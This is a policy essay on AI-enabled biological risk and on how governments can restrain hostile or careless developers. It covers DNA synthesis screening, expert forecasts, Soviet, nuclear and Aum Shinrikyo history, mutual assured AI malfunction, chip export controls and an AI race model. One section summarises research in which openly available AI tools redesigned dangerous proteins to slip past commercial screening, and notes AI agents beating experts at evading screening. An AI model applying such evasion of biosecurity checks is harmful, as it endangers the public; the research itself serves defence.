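All the laboratory results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, now well behind the frontier. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a newer trial. Reflection gave 20 people five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historic pandemic virus, ten with its Beam model and ten with Kimi K3. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. It also had no internet-only group, because Reflection wanted to know whether Beam would add to the danger from an already available model. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory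 trials for more capable models.

The trials also provide little evidence about trained scientists, who can spot a model's mistakes and already know how to work in a laboratory. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that Anthropic feared could support biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the chats, but no law required it to. The cases don't establish that any of the scientists meant harm, but they suggest that trained scientists are worth studying as well as novices.

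Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. They describe this as part of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. They also say that AI's scientific progress has increased concern about its misuse for biological weapons, which is a weaker claim than saying attackers now have the advantage.

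### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Even with a perfect plan, an attacker still has to make something physical. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that manufacture it to order, and these companies can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls DNA synthesis a chokepoint because it is where digital designs become physical material. The supplier can refuse an order even if the attacker has removed every safeguard from an open-weight model.

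AI could weaken this check by redesigning a dangerous protein so that it keeps its function but no longer resembles anything on the list. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). They used openly available AI tools to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, as heise online's *Study* reports. Thousands of the variants got through the screening.

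The researchers then worked with the screening companies to update the software. In a second test, it caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. Nobody had made the proteins in a laboratory, so some of the missed designs might not have worked. The companies had the update in place before the study came out, a much better result than the PHP developers achieved in October 2026.

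Screening works much better when suppliers check who their customers are and report suspicious orders, so that an attacker can't simply try again. If screening has a 3% failure rate and an attacker orders 100 different designs, each with an independent 3% chance of getting through, at least one would get through about 95% of the time. But the supplier would also refuse about 97 of that customer's orders. If the first refusal led to an investigation that stopped further orders, the attacker's chance of getting a design through would stay near 3%.

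Screening also works only if suppliers take part. A paper from the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, recommends that the United States require screening of every order longer than 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. It also recommends that suppliers verify customers and that a central system detect orders that someone has split into fragments. These proposals address real gaps, because a buyer refused by a careful supplier can go to a careless one. But suppliers are ordinary businesses, so a government can inspect and fine them, which it can't do to an anonymous attacker.

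Screening also faces a longer-term problem. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, says that current software looks for known proteins of concern and that predicting the danger of entirely new ones will be much harder. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that AI agents have already beaten the median expert on a test of evading screening. Suppliers will have to keep updating their systems.

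### What forecasters expect

Nobody can run a trial of an epidemic, so estimates of the overall risk depend on judgement. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. According to the study's abstract, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

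The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about two sets of safeguards. One would keep the most capable models closed and protect them against jailbreaks. The other would require DNA suppliers in major economies to screen customers and orders. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that with both in place, the predicted risk fell back close to its original level.

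If the experts are right, cutting the yearly risk from 1.5% to 0.3% would save at least 1,200 lives a year on average, since each of these epidemics kills at least 100,000 people. However, the study's conditions aren't met in late 2026. Companies publish the weights of models that are only months behind the frontier, and filtering biology out of the training data mainly hinders attackers who lack skill or suitable data. Reducing the risk therefore probably depends more on screening than the experts assumed.

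The institute later asked another group to predict the results of the Active Site trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, far more than actually did. The virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%.

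After learning the result, the group lowered its median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The definition of a major outbreak covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded but only 5% of the internet group did, the estimate rose to 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%. The risk presumably rose by less than the fivefold improvement in laboratory success because an attacker would still face the other obstacles.

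The 1.5% may have been too high, because most of the people in the earlier study were subject experts, and in the later study such experts overestimated AI's help more than the superforecasters did. But the forecasters also expected a repeat of the trial with 2026 models to find only a 7% success rate in the AI group, and the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found suggest that newer models could do better than that.

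### Predictions about the first AI-enabled terror attack

An attack wouldn't have to kill 100,000 people to be a disaster. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) makes nine testable predictions about how the first major attack with AI may happen, whether biological, chemical or digital, and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to one. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), co-author Stephen Casper defines a major attack as terrorism that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

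Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a frontier closed model with poor safeguards. This prediction excludes, among other possibilities, attackers who train their own model or defeat a well-protected closed one. If he is right, a developer who meant no harm will have made the attack easier by releasing a model without adequate protection.

The Belfer prediction will be hard to check if the attackers leave no record of the model they used. It also concerns only the first attack. Better safeguards on closed models might lead later attackers to use open ones, so the prediction supports protecting the targets as well as improving safeguards.

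### Defenses that work against any pathogen

Some defenses don't require knowing in advance which disease is coming or who made it, such as early detection, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and the ability to develop vaccines quickly. They would also help against natural pandemics and laboratory accidents, so they are worth having even if nobody attacks.

Early detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks sooner is about 25 times smaller (2^(14/3)). During the COVID-19 pandemic, many cities began testing sewage for the virus, but most sewage testing looks for a short list of known diseases. To notice an unfamiliar one, a laboratory has to read much more of the genetic material in each sample, which costs more and is far less common.

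Protective equipment works from the first day of an outbreak, if people have it. An N95 mask blocks at least 95% of particles in a standard test, though a loose fit makes it much less effective. Disposable masks are cheap, and a reusable respirator typically costs a few tens of dollars and can last for months. But many hospitals ran short of masks and respirators in early 2020, and factories needed time to catch up, so these defenses depend largely on what governments and hospitals have stockpiled.

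Clean air protects people even before anyone notices an outbreak. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light reduce the amount of live virus that people breathe in. In a well-mixed room where nothing else removes the virus, replacing the air five times an hour instead of once cuts the concentration of virus by 80%. Filters for a single room are cheap, but improving ventilation in every school, office and train is a huge job, and many older buildings were not designed for it.

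Together, these measures can stop an outbreak even when each is too weak alone. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If masks cut transmission by 40%, that number falls to 1.8, and the outbreak keeps growing. If cleaner air then cuts the remaining transmission by 45%, the number falls to 0.99, and the outbreak slowly shrinks.

Vaccines are slower. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first vaccine to complete a large trial that December, about 11 months later. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a target of 100 days. Even 100 days would be too slow by itself, because infections that doubled every week would multiply about 20,000-fold in that time. Masks, clean air and early warning would therefore be needed to hold back the outbreak until a vaccine arrived.

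Governments need such defenses most against an attacker they can't block. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defense. According to the analysis, withholding information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state, which has to be deterred. A state has its own scientists and can make its own DNA and AI. Masks and clean air would still protect people from its weapons, and a state would be less tempted to use a weapon that spreads poorly.

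## Historical cases of actors who refused to cooperate

A state that wants biological weapons badly enough can make its own, and the Soviet Union did so on an enormous scale after promising not to. This is the strongest historical case for the argument that AI safety research is futile.

### The Soviet Union and the Biological Weapons Convention

The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons program in November 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. Britain proposed an international ban, and the American and Soviet governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says that Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their program at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed. The program violated the treaty from the day the treaty took effect in March 1975. It grew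 to 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven factories that together could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

The treaty gave other countries no way to discover this. Britain's draft had included on-site inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. Biological weapons are also easy to hide, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow them for weapons. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that any country with a large pharmaceutical industry has such equipment and skills. The Soviet government ran much of the work through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, says the program was more secret than the country's nuclear weapons, since it was about to become illegal.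 Even inspectors might have missed much of it, because a factory that stood idle until wartime would have had no weapons in it.

An anthrax outbreak that killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 was a large clue that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons program. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* reports that Boris Yeltsin, who had been the local party boss, admitted in 1992 that the cause was a weapons accident. Better evidence came in 1989, when the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions in 1990 and 1991 when American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders to end the program, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Yeltsin's government later agreed to open the military laboratories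 to visitors, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996.

Soviet scientists may have believed that the other side was cheating too. Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed many of them, and all had attended briefings where the secret police claimed that the United States still had an offensive program. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist, also contributed a lot to the expansion. He seems to have promoted genetic engineering to the generals because weapons attracted money that medicine didn't. So a treaty could have affected the government's hostility. Inspections would at least have made the American decision to disarm harder to dismiss.

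The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal system for checking compliance. Richard Guthrie, in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), nonetheless gives it much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons never became as common as many people feared. His claim is hard to test, because many officers already doubted that the weapons were useful, and the United States had given them up before the treaty existed. Talks on a binding protocol collapsed in 2001. A working group is now trying again, but it operates by consensus, so Russia can block anything it dislikes. The United States has proposed using AI to check compliance, though CBW Events reported in December 2025 that many details were unresolved.

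### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than many people expected. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes John F. Kennedy's warning, during the 1960 election campaign, that new inventions might give 10, 15 or 20 countries a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Only five countries had tested a bomb by then. As president, Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that he could imagine "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with nuclear weapons in the 1970s. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine nuclear-armed countries today.

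Kennedy made his second forecast while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he was describing what might happen if the negotiations failed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial ban that summer, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 most other countries promised not to build bombs and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. The low number of nuclear states therefore doesn't show that the fear was foolish, since people may have kept the number low by acting on it.

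The scarcity of nuclear material did much to keep uncooperative actors from building bombs. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, expensive plants. A design is of little use without one of these materials. In a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Peter Bergen describes a meeting at which a Pakistani nuclear scientist sketched a bomb for Osama bin Laden. Bin Laden claimed to have the material already, but his group had very likely bought radioactive waste.

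The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan came closest to removing this obstacle. In the 1970s he took designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a Dutch company where he had worked. He used the designs in Pakistan's program, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Several governments were slow to stop him, but the trade depended on manufacturing and shipping thousands of precise metal parts. In October 2003 Western authorities stopped a ship carrying some of these parts to Libya.

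Libya gave up its program that December in return for better relations and an end to sanctions, before it had enriched enough uranium for a bomb. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990, when the threats on its borders were fading and it wanted to end its isolation. Inspectors couldn't have forced that decision, but they later compared the remaining uranium with the production records, which gave other countries a reason to believe the bombs were gone.

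North Korea shows the limits of these measures. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors' samples contradicted its account of how much plutonium it had made. Inspection worked, which it could not have done under the Biological Weapons Convention because that treaty has no inspection system. A 1994 deal froze plutonium production for about eight years in exchange for fuel and the promise of new reactors. After the deal collapsed, North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads. Its government has pointed to Libya as a warning, because NATO helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi eight years after he disarmed.

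North Korea, a poor and determined state, did build nuclear weapons, as the futility argument predicts, but it took decades. Some of the science for detecting weapons programs also worked without its consent. Seismic stations detected all six of its nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, although it never signed the treaty that bans all such tests.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that decided to hasten the end of the world, is probably the closest historical match for the hostile group that proponents of the futility argument have in mind. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Bergen says followers gave it hundreds of millions of dollars. The head of its biological program had studied virology at doctoral level.

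Between 1990 and 1993 the Aum Shinrikyo cult repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax bacteria in and around Tokyo. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even members who exposed themselves by accident, most likely because the cult never obtained a harmful strain of either. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

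Chemical weapons worked better for the cult. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study based on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his view that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel".

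Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the cult's failure as a sign that biological mass murder is much harder than people had claimed. Bleek partly agrees, because he thinks the cult would probably have failed at a later stage even with a harmful strain. But he blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might do better.

A chatbot might have identified some of Aum's mistakes, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI can now supply some tacit knowledge. But good advice is of little use to people who ignore bad results, and Aum sprayed its supposed toxin around Tokyo even though mice exposed to it had shown no ill effects. The cult also dismantled its weapons facilities in 1990 after police, who knew nothing about the weapons, arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. An AI adviser wouldn't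 have protected the cult from that sort of accident.

Research since then is mixed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts the 2024 planning exercise, which found no significant benefit from AI, with a December 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute. RAND found that AI models could guide users through technical steps in making biological weapons. The two studies measured different things, so they don't strictly conflict. The Combating Terrorism Center article also mentions interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, which had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of these uses involved biological or chemical weapons.

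Terrorists may prefer methods they know will work. The FBI concluded that a government biological weapons researcher sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. In 2016 a gunman with no such expertise killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. AI could change that preference if it made biological attacks reliable, not just possible.

### Too few attacks to estimate the odds

Bleek knew of only two attempts by non-state actors to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon: Aum's and the 2001 letters. Neither killed many people, but if every such attempt had a 50% chance of killing thousands, two failures in a row would still happen a quarter of the time. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. That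 makes it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what has been stopping people. CNAS (2011) quotes Danzig and his colleagues comparing the situation to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

The known cases are also a skewed sample, because they exclude any program that stayed secret. We know about Aum's program because of the subway attack, about the Soviet one largely because scientists defected, and about South Africa's bombs because its president announced them.

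A few cases can still refute sweeping claims. The Soviet program shows that signing a treaty is not enough to restrain a government, and Libya and South Africa show that not every state that starts building a terrible weapon ends up with one. But these cases can't provide a success rate to apply to the next hostile group, particularly one with tools that none of these actors had.

### Does the balance between attack and defense ever change?

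Because there are few historical cases, Maxwell Tabarrok looked at long-run statistics and argued that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, even when technology does. The share of the world's people who die in war each year varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though weapons advanced from swords to nuclear bombs. Computing became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, and hackers did not take over the world. Sequencing a human genome became about a million times cheaper, and biological attacks did not noticeably increase. Tabarrok tentatively suggested that attackers also have to defend themselves, so a new weapon rarely benefits only one side. He thought the burden of proof should fall on people who expect AI to be different.

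In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, Cullen O'Keefe agrees that the question matters but finds the war statistics less reassuring. He objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the offense-defense balance, because the balance describes a particular pair of opponents and because strong defenses can make a war longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. Changes in territory might be a better guide. Four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, which suggests that attackers have won quite often.

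He also points out that a temporary advantage may be enough. A conquered people gains nothing if its conqueror's weapons become less effective a century later. An AI also might not need to defend itself against its own weapons. If it made the air unbreathable, for instance, people would die and the AI might not be affected.

O'Keefe's last objection is that the worst wars have become deadlier. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people worldwide, but several later ones did. One reader suggested another explanation, that modern wars involve more of the world at once. A civil war that killed 4.5% of the people in a country with 1% of the world's population would add only 45 deaths per 100,000 to the global figure.

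O'Keefe is more convincing about what the graph measures. Tabarrok's figures are still useful evidence against the assumption that cheaper technology automatically leads to more attacks. But they provide little evidence about small groups, because a lone killer could become far more dangerous without visibly changing a graph of deaths in war. Tabarrok also wrote before the October 2026 surge in break-ins.

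### Bombs, germs and AI models

How far these cases apply to AI depends on how similar the technologies are.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | High, since each bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium | Low for anyone with a working strain | Almost nothing for anyone with the weights |
| Visibility | Large plants, and tests that shake the ground | Work that looks like ordinary medicine | Huge data centres for training, but private machines for running a downloaded model |
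| Chokepoint | Uranium and plutonium | Synthetic DNA, though some pathogens occur in nature | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Speed of spread | Nine nuclear states after 81 years | Years of work for a state, and no known success by terrorists | Four to seven months for open-weight models to match closed ones at hacking |

Training a frontier model is a little like enriching uranium, since both depend on scarce inputs, and some governments restrict sales of advanced chips for that reason. Running a model that someone else has published is more like growing bacteria. Khan's customers had to wait for shipments that could be intercepted, whereas a model's weights can be downloaded in hours. The nuclear record is therefore encouraging about hostile states that want to train their own frontier models, but much less so about criminals who download one.

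At least in computer security, AI differs from nuclear weapons in one helpful way. An atomic bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city today, but a hacking model loses much of its value if defenders use the adaptation buffer to fix the flaws it can find.

Open-weight models now take roughly four to seven months to match a frontier model's hacking ability, which is a short time by the standards of arms control. Diplomats had 21 years between North Korea's entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its first nuclear test. The working group on the Biological Weapons Convention has been negotiating for about four years and still has not agreed on a report.

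## Deterring hostile developers and denying them chips: proposals and results so far

Arms control is slow, and a government that plans to break a treaty can still sign it, as the Soviet Union did in 1972. Governments can also act against a hostile developer without relying on its promises, by threatening to punish it or by stopping others from selling it what it needs.

### Whom a threat can reach

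Deterrence means persuading someone not to attack by making the attack look like a bad bet. The defender needs the capability to hurt the attacker, a way to work out who attacked (attribution), and a threat that the attacker believes. An attacker who weighs gains against losses will hold back if

q × L > G

where G is what the attacker expects to gain, L is what the punishment would cost, and q is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the defender will identify the culprit and carry out the threat. Suppose a criminal gang expects to make $2 million from an attack, and its members value staying out of prison at $20 million. The threat of prison deters them only if they think q is above 10%. In a country that never extradites hackers, q may be close to zero.

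AI probably lowers q, because attackers who use open-weight models leave fewer traces. It also raises G by making attacks cheaper. Defenders can lower G again by repairing damage quickly, as in the game that Majumdar and Chavan studied.

States are the easiest hostile actors to deter. They have territory, an economy and leaders who usually want to stay in power, so L can be very large. But a threat must be proportionate to the offence to be credible; nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over stolen passwords. People who want to die, or to end the world as Aum Shinrikyo did, are close to impossible to deter, although the businesses that supply them usually can be deterred. Careless developers may be the easiest to deter, because governments can find and fine companies.

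### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) sets out the best-known plan for deterring states from pursuing a dangerous AI project. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the plan "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

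The argument is that rivals have a strong reason to stop a state's superintelligence project before anyone knows how it will turn out. If the state controls the superintelligence, it may be able to disarm everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.

The rival also has the means to stop a frontier project, which depends on huge data centres, power supplies and thousands of employees. Spies can steal its plans, an insider can quietly spoil a training run, hackers can attack the cooling or the electricity, and, as a last resort, missiles can destroy the buildings. Each state knows that the others could do this and expects its own bid for dominance to fail, so it doesn't make one. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that states are already in this position, because sabotaging such a project is easier than protecting it. They want to stabilise the standoff by spelling out how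 states would respond to each provocation, building data centres far from cities, and allowing some inspection.

Sabotage doesn't need the hostile developer's cooperation. But the plan is meant for states, and its authors don't expect it to restrain terrorists. Against terrorists, they recommend tracking chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards to models.

Critics doubt that a state would notice a rival's bid for dominance in time. A nuclear test shakes the ground, but a breakthrough in algorithms may cause no visible change outside a data centre. The usual reply is that deterrence does not require perfect detection. A state that thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught may still hold back, and it is hard to hide thousands of employees and a city's worth of electricity use. This reply is weaker if the decisive step is a software change that only a few people know about.

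It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing this process as a broad spectrum. At one end, AI models have for years helped with routine jobs such as making chips do arithmetic more efficiently. At the other, a model would build its successor without any human involvement. A government that wanted to bomb a data centre to stop this process would have to choose a point on that spectrum, and its rival might choose another. Defenders of the plan answer that Cold War thresholds were vague too, and that a state unsure where the line is may stay well away from it. This vagueness helps with a cautious state,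 but a bold one could sincerely believe that it had been attacked without cause.

The danger of escalation seems to me the hardest objection to answer. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this plan requires a state to strike first because of what a rival's computers might do later. Starting with quiet, reversible sabotage and keeping data centres away from cities would lower the risk of war. But a preventive strike can also backfire. Some historians think Saddam Hussein enlarged a secret nuclear program in response to Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. Supporters reply that doing nothing while a rival tries to build a superintelligence is also dangerous, which is true if the rival would succeed.

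There is little sign so far that fear of sabotage is holding developers back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at his own company. Neither of the two reasons he gave for slowing down was foreign sabotage.

### Withholding chips

Cutting off a developer's supplies requires cooperation from the suppliers but not from the developer, and it doesn't depend on guessing the developer's intentions or frightening it. For AI, the chokepoint is advanced chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have got around this by renting the chips in other countries' data centres and using them over the internet.

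A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that anyone who sells or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, and also to foreign subsidiaries of those companies.

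"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on, though it exempts many American-owned buyers.

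The rule seems to have affected Moonshot quickly. Before the rule, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described the company's search for chips in Europe. The week the government announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that Moonshot usually makes a major release every six months, and expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

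A longer interval between Kimi releases would give defenders a longer adaptation buffer. Suppose each new Kimi model is equally far behind the frontier on its release day. The newest one is then three months old on average if releases come every six months, and six months old if they come once a year. People who download Kimi models would therefore be three months further behind on average with yearly releases. But another company may release a strong open model in the meantime, and Moonshot's prediction is about a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened yet.

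According to the same report, Z.ai missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and one source blamed this partly on American companies' improving safeguards against distillation. If the source is right, safety work at those companies has helped slow a developer that never agreed to adopt it. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that the company says matches rivals three or four times its size. A chip shortage gives developers a strong reason to build more efficient models like this.

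### Smuggling and stockpiling

Chinese companies hurried to reserve computing power a week before the new rule took effect, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Nvidia had already begun to limit how much its partners abroad could rent to Chinese customers. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, puts the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million and rising.

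Other buyers break the law. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over at least $2.5 billion worth of equipment that allegedly went to China. Choudhury's *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (2026) reports that the group allegedly used fake equipment to fool an inspector. The US Department of Justice announced another case in October in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). These are charges, not convictions. They cover only people whom investigators caught, so total smuggling could be far larger.

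Smuggling on this scale shows that the controls often fail, but they may still have some effect. Rental prices suggest that legal and illegal buyers now face different markets. While the black-market price was rising, the legal cost of renting a B300 fell by about 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The fall in the legal price could have other causes. Still, a smuggler who has to bribe, lie and pay extra gets fewer chips for the same money, and a large training run needs many chips in one place.

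The rule does almost nothing to stop a criminal from running a published model, since eight H100s, about 1% of the rule's threshold, can run many large open models. The government also announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce its plan to control the export of some model weights, and the November rule formally removes that plan.

No one has shown that Moonshot or Z.ai is a hostile developer. Chip controls mostly slow companies that want to sell AI, and only indirectly hinder hostile actors who download those companies' models. The controls would affect a hostile state with its own chip industry less each year, and they give it a reason to build that industry faster.

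### Why developers who fear disaster still cut corners

In *Racing to the precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman use a simple model to explain why careless developers would risk a catastrophe they don't want. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

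If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and there are n teams, each will settle on a safety level of

s = μ / (n × e)

or on 1, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams make things worse because each is less likely to win, and a team benefits from its own safety work only when it wins. If everyone's capability is public, what matters is the leader's advantage over the team in second place, Δ. The leader can then afford a safety level of Δ / e, again up to 1. If it took more care, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake.

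With μ = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 61% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% |

Information can make a race more dangerous. If two teams know they are nearly level, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both keep cutting precautions until very few are left. A team that knows nothing can't be sure that a small cut would change the result. The danger falls if skill matters more than risk-taking. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is zero without information and 23% with it.

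The numbers are not forecasts, because real races have more than one winner and a real developer may stop when something goes wrong. But the model helps distinguish careless developers from hostile ones. Suppose researchers find a way to get the same safety for half the delay. Each team's safety level doubles, so with four teams, e = 1 and no information, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 50%, even though the teams' motives haven't changed. A developer who wants the disaster would still choose no safety, however little delay it caused.

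An agreement could do even better. If all four teams promised full safety and kept their word, there would be no disaster, and each would have a 25% chance of winning safely, compared with about 6% without the agreement. But each team would have a reason to cheat. If one secretly cut its safety to 0.7 while the others kept their promise, its chance of winning would rise to 55% and its chance of winning safely to 38%. So the teams need some way to check on each other, which requires information about how careful each team is being, not only how close it is to winning.

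### What anyone has promised

People who work at the leading companies describe their own position similarly. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, since the world doesn't have them yet.

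International arrangements are limited so far. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes this in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In November, six countries including France and Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

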